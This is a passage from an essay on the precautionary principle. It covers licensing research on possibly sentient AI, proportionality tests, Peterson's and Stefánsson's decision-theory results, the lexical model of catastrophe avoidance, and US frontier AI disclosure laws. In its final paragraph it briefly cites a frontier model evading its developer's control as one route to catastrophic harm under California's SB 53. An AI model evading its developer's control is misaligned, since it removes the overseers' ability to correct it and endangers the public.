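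- The company explains why the possible benefits of the work justify the risk.
- An independent panel assesses that explanation.
- The company immediately publishes any behaviour that scientists would treat as a sign of sentience in an animal.
- The company discloses what work it is doing, and how many sentience candidates it is producing and of what kinds.

British law already requires licences for research on sentient animals, and the reviewers must keep commercial secrets. Birch admits that a licensing scheme, like a ban, has to define which work it covers. But an overly broad definition does less damage in a licensing scheme, because a company can carry on working under an unnecessary licence but not under an unnecessary ban.

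Licensing is less clearly adequate. A code of practice would make companies explain and disclose their work, but it would not prevent suffering that nobody knows how to detect. A ban fails the necessity test only if some less harmful measure reduces the risk enough, so Birch's case against Metzinger depends on how well licensing would work. Birch calls the choice between a ban and licensing a difficult judgement.

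#### Regulating ahead of the technology

Birch's run-ahead principle could support a licensing scheme even if no AI system is yet a sentience candidate. Under this principle, regulation of sentient AI should go further than the risks of current technology would justify, and should also take account of "credible future trajectories". Birch proposes this because a sudden breakthrough could produce a sentience candidate before anyone had discussed how to treat it.

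Under the run-ahead principle, regulators still choose measures in proportion to the threat, but they count future risks along with present ones. Similarly, a city that expects heavier floods in twenty years can reasonably build a flood wall higher than this year's river requires. Its height should be in proportion to the floods the city expects over the life of the wall.

But the principle doesn't specify how far ahead to look or how strict to be, so a sufficiently alarming forecast could seem to justify almost any measure. We therefore have to read "credible" as requiring enough knowledge of the threat to justify the measure. This requirement is easiest to meet for measures that are inexpensive, slow to set up and easy to reverse. A government could establish a licensing office now and delay the strictest rules until researchers find specific signs of sentience. Metzinger's ban would need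 a much better forecast because its drawbacks would begin immediately.

#### McClelland's objection

In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, the philosopher McClelland (2026) argues that nobody can confidently apply a precautionary principle to AI sentience. As he describes it, the principle requires precautions once the probability that an AI is sentient passes some threshold. But any estimate of that probability has a wide margin of error. If the threshold were 10% and a careful estimate ran from 1% to 40%, nobody could tell whether the AI had passed it. He doesn't expect better tests to solve the problem, because he thinks consciousness is unusually hard to explain scientifically.

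A ban on creating AI systems that might be conscious has the same problem. Developers would have to know which systems are certainly not conscious, and people disagree about that too. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think the question is open. Lori Marino replied to *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2025), a journal summary of Birch's framework, under the title "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient".

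McClelland proposes asking instead whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the eye cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experience without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, if researchers showed that an AI had no states that would feel good or bad, they could rule out suffering without settling whether it was conscious. Judgements about these states would also be uncertain, but ordinary research could reduce the uncertainty.

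We can choose a sensible precaution even though, as McClelland rightly says, nobody can place an AI precisely. Birch's threshold is a judgement about what it would be irresponsible to ignore, not a number. An estimate that runs from 1% to 40% may be a good reason to pay for research or to require a company to report what it finds. Birch also has a category for systems that fall short of the threshold, so those just below it would still receive attention. The exact position of the threshold matters less when the precautions increase in steps.

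The objection is much stronger against expensive measures. McClelland takes the precautionary principle to require only fairly cheap ones, but Birch sets no such limit and thinks, for example, that banning octopus farming would be proportionate. A comparable ban for AI would make the threshold matter a great deal, and answering McClelland's question about good and bad states could then help show which systems need no protection. But it would rule out very few systems if nearly every capable AI turned out to have such states.

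### Is proportionality cost-benefit analysis renamed?

According to the Commission, these tests involve more than adding up costs and benefits. In its view, examining costs and benefits includes an economic analysis where one is appropriate and possible, but also covers things such as whether the public would accept a measure. It adds that a society may be willing to pay more to protect something it values highly, such as health.

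This shows only that proportionality takes more than money into account, and a cost-benefit analyst can put a high value on health too. The Commission is also unclear about how much priority health should have. In one place it says that protecting health "takes precedence over economic considerations", and in another that health should have "greater weight". If health merely has greater weight, a large enough economic loss could still outweigh a small danger to health, which strict precedence would rule out, much as in rankings that give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. Only the strict reading is clearly incompatible with cost-benefit analysis, and it would justify ruinous spending to prevent trivial dangers.

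In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kaivanto (2025) accepts much of what the critic says and sees no harm in it. European industry groups have promoted the innovation principle since 2013 as a complement to precaution. Under this principle, regulators should fully assess how their proposals would affect innovation. Kaivanto says it guided the development of the EU's AI Act. Some people see it as a way for companies to neutralise the precautionary principle.

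Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to weigh the consequences of blocking a safe innovation against those of allowing a harmful one. If wrongly blocking it would be much less harmful than wrongly allowing it, regulators should block it. If the reverse is true, they should allow it. In between, they should wait and monitor, perhaps by letting a company test its product on a small scale under supervision.

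Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Blocking a safe product would cost society $50 million, and allowing a dangerous one would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of wrongly blocking the product is 90% of $50 million, or $45 million. The expected cost of wrongly allowing it is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. If scientists have no evidence that could distinguish a dangerous product from a safe one, regulators should block it under Kaivanto's model, because $45 million is less than $100 million. Better evidence can justify waiting, because regulators can then use monitoring to tell whether they are about to block a safe product or allow a dangerous one.

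The strong forms do conflict. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that speculative concerns should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. According to Kaivanto, this position mirrors the strictest precautionary principles. Each side treats something as so valuable that no amount of anything else could make up for losing it, so they have no basis for trading one off against the other.

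Kaivanto also has regulators use cost-benefit analysis to choose among interventions. His weak precaution is therefore close to cost-benefit analysis with careful attention to mistakes. It is less suited to the cases that concern Steel most, where scientists have no tested model and the 10% in the example would be a guess. If the true figure were 4%, allowing the product would have the lower expected cost, $40 million rather than $48 million, and regulators following the model would allow it.

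Birch's tests differ more clearly from cost-benefit analysis, because they can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a factory does $100 million of expected damage a year, and a panel decides that $50 million is acceptable. One filter costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of damage. A better filter costs $15 million and prevents $70 million. Under cost-benefit analysis, the better filter is preferable, because its net benefit is $55 million instead of $40 million. Under Birch's necessity test, the cheaper filter is enough, so the extra $5 million is unnecessary.

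Now suppose the panel will accept only $20 million of damage. The only filter that achieves this costs $90 million and prevents $80 million of damage. It fails a cost-benefit test but passes Birch's adequacy and necessity tests. So proportionality can require either less protection than cost-benefit analysis or more, depending on how much damage people choose to accept. A panel could remove the difference by always choosing the level with the greatest net benefit, but the tests don't require this.

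Applegate worries that concern about cost has gradually weakened the precautionary principle, turning it "from a tiger to a housecat". That is a danger if regulators choose the acceptable level of harm only after hearing what each measure would cost industry. It is less of a danger if they first ask what harm people would tolerate, though few people can answer that without some idea of what the measures would cost.

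### Who decides the acceptable price

As Munthe complains, Steel leaves open the ethical question of how much people should give up for safety. Munthe's own ethics of risk would allow that amount to be large or small depending on the circumstances, but Munthe gives reasons for the difference.

Whether a precaution is proportionate can depend on how much weight harm to future generations is given. Economists often discount future harms, counting them for less the later they occur. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $19 billion of damage a century from now counts as about $1 billion today, so spending $5 billion now to prevent it would be worthwhile only without the discount. Steel wants to treat generations impartially, and argues that a rational decision-maker needs a plan that later generations will be willing to continue. Munthe replies that they might willingly continue a policy that discounted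 the future, and that the plan leaves out people who live after it ends. Deciding whether to spend the $5 billion therefore requires an ethical judgement about how much future harm counts, because neither efficiency nor later generations' willingness to continue the plan can settle it.

Birch argues that the public should make such judgements. He warns of a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers build their own priorities into what looks like technical advice. When scientists advised the British government in March 2020 to close schools as soon as practicable, they implicitly judged that keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed justified the harm to children. Birch points out that no democratic process had examined this judgement, though he doesn't say it was wrong. He thinks replacing the scientists with ethicists wouldn't help, because ethicists can explain a conflict between values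 but have no special knowledge of how much each value should count.

He considers three alternatives to citizens' panels:

- Elected politicians answer to voters, but elections rarely turn on such risks, and parties have little reason to protect beings that cannot vote. Birch would still leave the final decision to them, with the panels as advisers.
- Referendums involve everyone, but a country can't keep holding them each time the evidence changes.
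- Experts could compare all harms on a single scale, such as years of life adjusted for well-being. But choosing the scale is itself a value judgement, and nobody knows how many such years for a dog would equal one for a human.

Cost-benefit analysis can still be used despite the last objection. Birch would let experts present its results to the panel, as long as the panel is free to reject the values the analysis assumes.

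Whoever writes a panel's shortlist of options can decide much of the result. In 2020 Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, chose from moderate options that experts had prepared, and Birch could find no sign that it had considered the Green Party's proposed carbon tax of £500 a tonne. Vague options are also a problem. Nearly all the members supported forests, but they did not choose between planting 30 million trees a year and 100 million. Birch proposes publishing a detailed shortlist in advance and letting outside groups force the addition of any feasible option.

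It is also hard to separate the experts' role from the citizens'. Bozzini and Stokes point out that in the neonicotinoid case, the Commission's deadline for the scientific assessment fell before new guidance on testing was ready. The deadline affected which evidence the scientists could use, but it was also a political choice about how long bees should wait for protection. A panel that received only the finished assessment would not have seen that choice.

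Chance also affects a panel's vote. If the public were evenly divided about a measure, random panels of 150 people would often split 54% to 46% one way or the other, so a narrow vote is weak evidence of what the country thinks. A large majority, or agreement among several panels, is stronger evidence.

Even a unanimous panel would not fully satisfy Munthe, because a fair procedure can still produce an unjust decision. A panel of humans might care too little about AI systems, just as voters do. However, Birch's procedure requires somebody to state what level of risk is acceptable and defend it to the people who will bear the burden of the precaution. An ethical theory could then help the panel debate that level without having to settle it alone.

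## Ranking options when each carries some risk of catastrophe

Sometimes every option, including doing nothing, might end in catastrophe. A version of the precautionary principle often cannot guide the choice in such cases, because the precaution and the activity both meet its conditions. The government still has to choose, so it needs some way to rank dangerous options. In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle cannot provide one. He proved that a rule giving special weight to catastrophes contradicts other rules that most people would want a decision-maker to follow.

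### Peterson's proof

Peterson assumes only that outcomes can be ranked by how bad they are and, separately, by how likely they are, not that anyone can put numbers on the dangers. Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning so bad that people should avoid them if possible, even when the risk comes with enormous benefits.

In the symbols below, X ≻ Y means that X is better than Y, X ∼ Y that they are equally good, and X ≽ Y that X is at least as good as Y. L(X) is the likelihood that X ends in a fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, lists the four conditions of Peterson's more powerful theorem:

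- *Precaution*, which Peterson calls PP(δ). Suppose X and Y could each lead to a fatal outcome, the two outcomes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end that way, then X is better. In symbols, if L(Y) is greater than L(X) by at least δ, then X ≻ Y.
- *Archimedes*. A better chance of ordinary benefits can exactly make up for some increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome. In symbols, for a given X there is a Y such that L(Y) > L(X) and X ∼ Y.
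- *Total order*. Every pair of acts has a ranking, and the ranking is transitive: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Dominance*. If X turns out at least as well as Y in every possible state of the world, then Y is not better than X. In symbols, if X(s) ≽ Y(s) for every state s, then Y ≻ X is false.

No ranking can satisfy all four. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) later gave a proof that does not need dominance. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a chemical plant can run at four speeds. The chance of a fatal explosion is 2% at the slowest speed, 2.4% at the next, then 2.8%, and 3.2% at the fastest. A gap of one percentage point or more counts as sufficient.

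1. Each speed is only 0.4 points riskier than the one before it, so the precaution condition does not apply to neighbouring speeds.
2. By the Archimedean condition, some amount of extra output would make up for each small increase in risk. Suppose the plant's output rises by that much at every step. Each speed is then at least as good as the one before it.
3. By transitivity, the fastest speed is at least as good as the slowest.
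4. The fastest speed is 1.2 points riskier than the slowest, so by the precaution condition the slowest speed is better. This contradicts step 3.

Peterson's other theorem concerns a cruder rule, under which two acts are equally good whenever they are equally likely to end in some fatal outcome. Suppose two dams each have a 2% chance of a deadly collapse, which would most likely kill 1,000 people at the first dam and 10,000 at the second. The rule ranks the dams as equal, although the first is plainly better. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024), who generalised both theorems, notes that a defender of precaution might drop this part of the rule and let other considerations break the tie.

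### Boyer-Kassem's replies

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the proof but rejects several of its assumptions, above all the Archimedean condition. If a fatal outcome is so bad that even enormous benefits cannot justify risking it, extra output cannot make up for a greater chance of an explosion. People who believe this already reject the Archimedean condition, so violating it does not make them incoherent. *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) concludes that the theorem only identifies where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. It also quotes Peterson's admission that the "key intuition" behind the condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2017) still maintains that precaution fails as a decision rule.

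Boyer-Kassem is right that a contradiction among four conditions doesn't show which of them to give up. But giving up the Archimedean condition means refusing to accept any added risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits, and few defenders of precaution want to do that.

He also objects that PP(δ) compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking, and its managers can send in the repair team under either of two plans. Here it is with invented numbers:

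| | Ways the team might die | Chance of each | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 5 | 4% | 20% |
| Plan Y | 1 | 10% | 10% |

PP(δ) favours plan X because each of its five ways of dying has a probability of 4%, compared with 10% for death under the alternative. But plan X's total risk of death is 20%, twice as high. Peterson replied that it would be better to describe the five ways of dying as one. Boyer-Kassem wants a general rule for when to treat different outcomes as one, since the five might be explosions of different devices, with slightly different results.

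Stefánsson answers by applying PP(δ) only where there is clearly one fatal outcome. A general precautionary rule should still give sensible advice in such simple cases. This answer works because the chemical plant faces only one kind of disaster and the contradiction still arises.

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that nobody can rank outcomes nobody has thought of. Before scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer, for example, no regulator had listed it as a possible harm. Peterson replied that the theorem requires only that the rankings exist, not that decision-makers know them. Stewart adds that it is hard to see what precaution could recommend without at least a rough, provisional list of outcomes.

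Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, this would include preferring false positives in research and considering the views of all the experts. That could change what a government believes about a danger, but the government would still need a rule for deciding what to do.

### Weaker trade-offs and the problem of many small risks

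Steel objected to the word "exactly" in the Archimedean condition. A regulator may only be able to sort evidence into rough grades such as "strong" and "minimal", and outcomes into grades such as "good" and "poor". Such a regulator cannot say what increase in benefits would exactly balance a given increase in danger.

Stefánsson avoids this objection with a condition he calls Weak Archimedes, under which some benefit *at least* makes up for some increase in danger. In symbols, for a given X there is a Y such that L(Y) > L(X) and Y ≽ X. The argument about the chemical plant used only this weaker condition, so precaution still conflicts with transitivity. Stefánsson finds it too implausible to claim that such trade-offs are never acceptable. He points out that most people support AI research for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses, even though they know that many scholars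 have warned of catastrophe. They could be wrong to accept this trade. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the result to show which principles a defender of precaution must give up.

A defender could try to stop the argument by accepting smaller and smaller increases in risk, such as 0.4 points, then 0.2, then 0.1. The total increase would always stay below 0.8 points, and so below the one point that counts as sufficient. But this would set a ceiling of 2.8% that no amount of extra output could justify reaching.

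Stefánsson also examines a rule that ranks every act whose risk is at most some threshold *t* above every act whose risk is greater: if L(X) ≤ *t* < L(Y), then X ≻ Y. This rule need not violate transitivity, provided Weak Archimedes does not apply to an act whose risk is exactly *t*. But it can give different answers depending on whether the parts of a decision are judged separately or together.

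Suppose the threshold is 1%, and ten useful pesticides each carry an independent 0.3% chance of killing all of a country's bees. Each pesticide is below the threshold, so a regulator considering them one at a time judges each on its ordinary merits and approves it. But together the ten carry a risk of almost 3%, so a regulator considering them as a set should not approve them all, even though the pesticides do not interact and no new evidence has arrived.

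This violates a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts don't affect each other, then it should be at least as good overall. He admits that breaking this condition may not be incoherent, but in practice a regulator would have to consider together every pesticide that anyone will ever want to sell to be sure of staying below the threshold.

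The regulator could instead keep a running total and stop approving pesticides when the combined risk reaches 1%. It would then approve the first three pesticides and reject the fourth, even if the fourth was the most useful. Reserving some of the permitted risk for later applicants would help, but the regulator would have to guess what they will invent.

Ordinary expected-utility reasoning avoids this problem. If each pesticide's benefits outweigh 0.3% of the harm of losing the bees, the benefits of all ten outweigh 3% of that harm. The pesticides' combined risk is slightly less than 3%, so approving each one is consistent with approving the set.

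### Options that nobody can compare

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to outcomes that people can't compare, such as profits in one country and deaths in another. Stewart extends it by asking which options are acceptable rather than which are better. Someone torn between patriotism and pacifism might find it acceptable either to enlist or to refuse, without thinking the two choices equally good.

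Write C({X, Y}) for the set of acceptable options when the choice is between X and Y. Stewart needs only two conditions:

- *Precaution*. If Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe, only X is acceptable: C({X, Y}) = {X}. As before, this covers acts with one catastrophic outcome each, neither of them negligibly unlikely.
- *Trade-off*. There is at least one such pair in which Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe and is acceptable anyway.

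These conditions contradict each other. The proof doesn't assume transitivity or dominance, and it holds even if some options and likelihoods can't be compared.

It is so short because the trade-off condition is an exception to a rule that allows none. Stewart calls this condition weaker than Stefánsson's, and it is weaker in one respect, because it needs only a single pair of options. But the risks of those two options must differ by a sufficient amount, whereas Stefánsson's proof can begin with tiny differences. The manager of the chemical plant could accept each increase of 0.4 points and still deny that any benefit would justify an increase of a whole point. Because Stefánsson's theorem includes transitivity, it shows that this manager is making a mistake, which Stewart's theorem does not show.

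Stewart's result shows that defenders of precaution cannot rely on incomparability. If two options are incomparable in the sense that either is acceptable, then the more dangerous one is acceptable, which the precaution condition forbids. A defender might instead mean that no benefit can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. In that case the options are comparable, and the safer one always ranks higher.

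### The lexical model

In 2021, the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches turned the idea that the safer option should always be chosen into a decision rule. Under this rule, the first priority is to minimise the probability of catastrophe, and ordinary costs and benefits only break ties. They call the rule lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

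As Stefánsson sets it out, the model gives every outcome two scores. The first score, *u*₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. If *p*(*s* | A) is the probability of state *s* when someone chooses act A, the expected scores are:

- EU₁(A) = Σ *p*(*s* | A) × *u*₁(A, *s*)
- EU₂(A) = Σ *p*(*s* | A) × *u*₂(A, *s*)

Because *u*₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁(A) is minus the probability that A ends in catastrophe. B is better than A if EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or if EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

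Like alphabetical order, this ranking cannot be circular. It also avoids Sunstein's paralysis, because it can rank dangerous options without requiring any of them to be safe. In the case of the leaking nuclear plant, it combines the risks from all the ways the team might die and puts plan Y first.

Peterson's and Stefánsson's proofs don't apply to the model because it violates their trade-off conditions. It implies that the chemical plant should run at its slowest speed, however much it could produce at the next speed up. It also implies that if banning the ten pesticides carried no risk to the bees, the regulator should ban each of them, and therefore all of them. The model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which rules out outcomes so bad that people should refuse even a tiny chance of them in return for a good enough chance of something better.

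Giving catastrophe an infinite negative value makes it outweigh everything else, but fails to distinguish between options that each carry some risk of catastrophe. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) illustrates this with a patient who will die without treatment and a doctor who has three drugs that cure the disease but might trigger a fatal reaction. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with the first drug, 1% with the second and one in a hundred million with the third. Multiplying an infinite negative value by any of these probabilities gives the same infinite result, so the three drugs come out equally bad. The lexical model correctly ranks the third drug best because it compares the probabilities themselves.

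### Dividing resources among several catastrophes

A government that faces several possible catastrophes has to decide how much to spend on preventing each. Steel and Bartha extended the lexical model to this problem and proved which division of resources is best under various assumptions. Stefánsson reports that when the catastrophes are equally bad and could all happen, the best division minimises their expected number. When they are "terminal" catastrophes, such as human extinction, after which nothing that happens makes any difference, the best division minimises the probability that any of them happens.

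These two aims can require different budgets. Suppose a government faces two independent dangers and can either split its money evenly or spend nearly all of it on the second:

| | First danger | Second danger | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 36% |
| Mostly on the second | 38% | 1% | 0.39 | 38.6% |

If the dangers are floods that would each destroy a different city, the government should spend mostly on the second, because that slightly lowers the expected number of cities lost. If either danger would end humanity, the even split is better. It carries a 4% chance that both catastrophes would occur, but both together would be no worse than one.

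Steel and Bartha also explain how the model can recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns, even though it gives prevention absolute priority. One possible reason is that the model aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe over the long run. A country that ruined its economy to build flood walls might be unable to repair them or to fight a later epidemic. But schools and farms would matter to this calculation only because they help prevent catastrophes, and their other benefits would still count only in a tie.

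The results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the lexical model to include ethical catastrophes. Their example is the ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, imposed because HIV is more common among them. If a government regards discrimination as an ordinary harm, the lexical model allows the ban for any reduction in the risk of a catastrophic infection. If discrimination can itself be catastrophic, precaution no longer automatically favours the ban.

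### A small reduction in risk at any price

In a hypothetical case where a government is choosing a policy on advanced AI, a full halt is riskier than staged limits because some developers would carry on in secret.

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary utility |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6% | 100 |
| Staged limits | 4% | 80 |
| Full halt | 4.5% | 20 |

Staged limits rank first under the lexical model because they have the lowest probability of catastrophe. Many people would also choose them, since they remove a third of the risk and keep most of the benefits.

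Now suppose better enforcement lowers the risk of catastrophe under a full halt to 3.9%. The model then ranks the halt above the limits because its risk is a tenth of a percentage point lower, even though it provides three-quarters less ordinary utility. The halt would still rank higher if its utility were minus a million.

Someone who maximises expected utility has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. If it would be a loss of C units, the limits are worth 80 − 0.04C and the halt is worth 20 − 0.039C. The halt is better than the limits only if 0.001C is greater than 60, so C must be greater than 60,000. A similar calculation shows that continuing is the best option if C is less than 1,000. Staged limits are best if C is between 1,000 and 60,000.

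The halt may still be justified, since if the catastrophe is human extinction, its cost may be far more than 60,000 units. But if the halt lowered the risk only to 3.9999%, a catastrophe would have to cost more than 60 million units to justify it, and the lexical model would still choose it. The model is consistent, but it doesn't require a precaution to be in proportion to what it achieves. Steel's efficiency requirement favours the less costly of the precautions that qualify, whereas in the lexical model cost matters only when two probabilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens with real estimates.

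Nobody could estimate such risks to a tenth of a percentage point, so under the model, the choice between the limits and the halt would depend mostly on errors in the estimates. The government might therefore treat risks within half a point of each other as equal, but its choices could then form a cycle, as in Stefánsson's proof about PP(δ). Suppose it has three policies, with risks of 4%, 4.4% and 4.8% and utilities of 80, 90 and 100. It would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, because in each case the risks count as equal and the chosen policy has more utility. But it would choose the first over the third, because the first's risk is 0.8 points lower.

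Rounding every risk to the nearest whole percentage point would prevent the circle, but the ranking could then depend on which side of a rounding boundary an estimate falls. Risks of 3.4% and 3.6% would round to 3% and 4%, and no benefit could make up for the difference.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that any lexical model of precaution has at least one of three problems: a tiny difference has extreme effects, choices can run in a circle, or sometimes no choice is permissible.

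His main example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. Suppose it would be a catastrophe if 10,000 patients needed intensive care. The government's health experts all agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, which is not a catastrophe, so a large enough economic gain could justify keeping the country open. Then another expert, who is unreliable, predicts one more patient, making 10,000. Because there is some chance that he is right, the lexical model now implies that no economic gain could justify avoiding a lockdown.

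A defender could reply that the number is not arbitrary if hospitals have exactly 9,999 intensive-care beds. Stefánsson answers that even then only one patient would go without a bed, which would be tragic but could hardly justify treating the two outcomes so differently. A defender could also reply that every death is a catastrophe, as Steel and Bartha suggest in discussing how hospitals choose among COVID-19 patients. This view may be reasonable for the staff of a small hospital ward, but Stefánsson thinks it is wrong for a government setting national policy.

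A vague threshold would make the government's preferences circular, though it might seem more sensible than a sharp one. Under a vague threshold, one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, just as losing one hair never makes someone bald. Suppose each policy in a long series leads to one more patient than the last and enough extra money to make up for it. The government should then prefer each policy to the one before. But the last policy leads to a clearly catastrophic number of patients, so the government should also prefer the first policy to the last.

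The defender might say that somewhere in the middle of the series it is indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. If the government may then choose either, its choices can still form a cycle. If both are forbidden, it has no permissible option, which is the paralysis the model was supposed to prevent.

The intensive-care example is less troubling with real forecasts, because experts seldom predict a firm maximum. They might estimate a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 patients without a lockdown and a 3% chance with one. Moving the threshold to 10,001 would barely change these figures, and the lockdown would still be much safer. The exact threshold matters mainly when two options are almost equally dangerous.

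#### Harms that either happen or do not

Some harms have no such series of small steps. Stefánsson accepts for the sake of argument that human extinction is one of them, since almost going extinct may be different in kind from going extinct. A threshold at extinction would then separate two very different outcomes. One could still argue that extinction is a matter of degree, because what counts is the total number of people who will ever live. A climate tipping point might be another such harm.

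Even if extinction is all or nothing, its probability can be higher or lower. In 2008 a few critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that could destroy humanity. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, concluded that there was no danger, because collisions of the same kind happen constantly in nature. Stefánsson thinks that CERN was right to go ahead, but that nobody could be completely certain the critics were wrong. If the experiment raised the probability of extinction at all, the lexical model would have forbidden it, whatever its benefits.

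The same reasoning would affect everyday life if each accidental death counted as a catastrophe. Smith mentions driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive could kill someone, so a person who gave lives strict priority over headaches would have to stay at home.

Ignoring risks below a *de minimis* threshold is the obvious remedy, but it creates problems whether the threshold is sharp or vague. If it is sharp, a second dissenting professor might raise the estimated risk from just below it to just above it, and CERN would have to abandon the experiment. If it is vague, the ranking can become circular again. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a richer economy in return for a negligible chance of extinction, then a still richer one for a very slightly greater chance, and so on. Each offer looks better than the last, until the chance of extinction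 is no longer negligible.

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. Stefánsson had objected to an earlier version of this idea because a precise measure of abnormality would need a precise cutoff too.

Stefánsson considers the problem with probabilities less troubling than the one about intensive care, because it follows so directly from the model that supporters should expect it. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the model implies Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. People who already believe that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth any ordinary loss will not see the problem as an objection to the model.

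### When the lexical model is good enough

Bartha and DesRoches defend their model mainly by arguing that it accurately describes how precautionary reasoning handles real cases. They also consider it a practical tool, because decision-makers often can't estimate how bad a catastrophe would be, or the relevant probabilities, precisely enough to calculate expected utility. Steel and Bartha also say that the lexical model may be a good enough approximation, and may lead to better decisions in practice than a model that requires precise figures. Stefánsson accepts that they may be right. His examples require unusually exact forecasts and long series of options that governments rarely face.

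In the AI example, the practical defence works for the choice between staged limits and continuing. The lexical model ranks the limits higher, and so does expected utility whenever the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1,000 units. If everyone thinks the loss is at least 10,000, nobody needs to settle the exact figure. But the choice between the limits and a halt with a 3.9% risk depends on whether the loss exceeds 60,000, and here the lexical model can be badly wrong.

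Regulators can check for this by dividing the ordinary utility that a safer option gives up by the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The result is how bad a catastrophe must be to justify the safer option. For the limits, it is 20 divided by 0.02, or 1,000. If the result is far below any reasonable estimate of the harm, the lexical model is safe to use. If it is not, regulators can no longer give safety absolute priority and have to decide how bad the catastrophe would be.

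Even without precise probabilities, regulators can ask whether the difference in risk between options is clearly larger than the likely error in the estimates. A rough judgement may be enough to show that one option is much safer than another, but it cannot support a choice between options whose risks differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Considering trade-offs before precaution

Stewart discusses a rule, E + Γ, that reverses the order of the lexical model. Regulators first keep only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one set of probabilities they consider reasonable. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected utility across all such sets is highest.

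Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, and experts divide into optimists and pessimists:

| Option | Ordinary utility | Optimists' risk | Optimists' expected utility | Pessimists' risk | Pessimists' expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0.5% | 50 | 6% | −500 |
| Staged limits | 80 | 0.4% | 40 | 4% | −320 |
| Full halt | 20 | 0.3% | −10 | 3.9% | −370 |

The lexical model would choose the halt under either set of probabilities. Under E + Γ, the government first rejects the halt because neither group ranks it best. It then chooses staged limits, whose lowest expected utility is −320, over continuing, whose lowest is −500. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100,000 units, both groups would rank the halt first and the government would choose it. So the choice under this rule still depends on how severe the catastrophe would be, and a small reduction in risk does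 not justify unlimited losses.

One drawback is that the government has to put a figure on the catastrophe, or at least a range of figures. Stewart acknowledges that committed supporters of precaution may also dislike the order of the steps, because an option must do well in a comparison of costs and benefits before its safety counts.

This can eliminate a sensible compromise. Suppose optimists value continuing at 100, staged limits at 45 and a halt at 0, while pessimists value them at 0, 45 and 100. Neither group ranks the limits first, nor would someone halfway between them, for whom continuing and halting would each be worth 50. The government must therefore reject the limits in the first step, although they are the only option worth at least 45 whichever group is right.

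## Disclosure, testing and audit rules for AI under these requirements

American states have so far regulated advanced AI with measures much milder than a halt. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. All three laws mainly require developers of the most advanced models, called "frontier" models, to disclose how they deal with catastrophic risks. None requires developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

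Steel's favoured version of the principle for catastrophes calls for at least significant restrictions. Disclosure laws would not count as precautions under it, because a company that publishes a safety plan can carry on much as before. They need a version with a milder remedy, such as gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on roughly these grounds. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets them act in the meantime and produces evidence that can guide later laws.

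### The harm condition in the law

SB 53 has its own harm condition, which it calls catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition, a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model might do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

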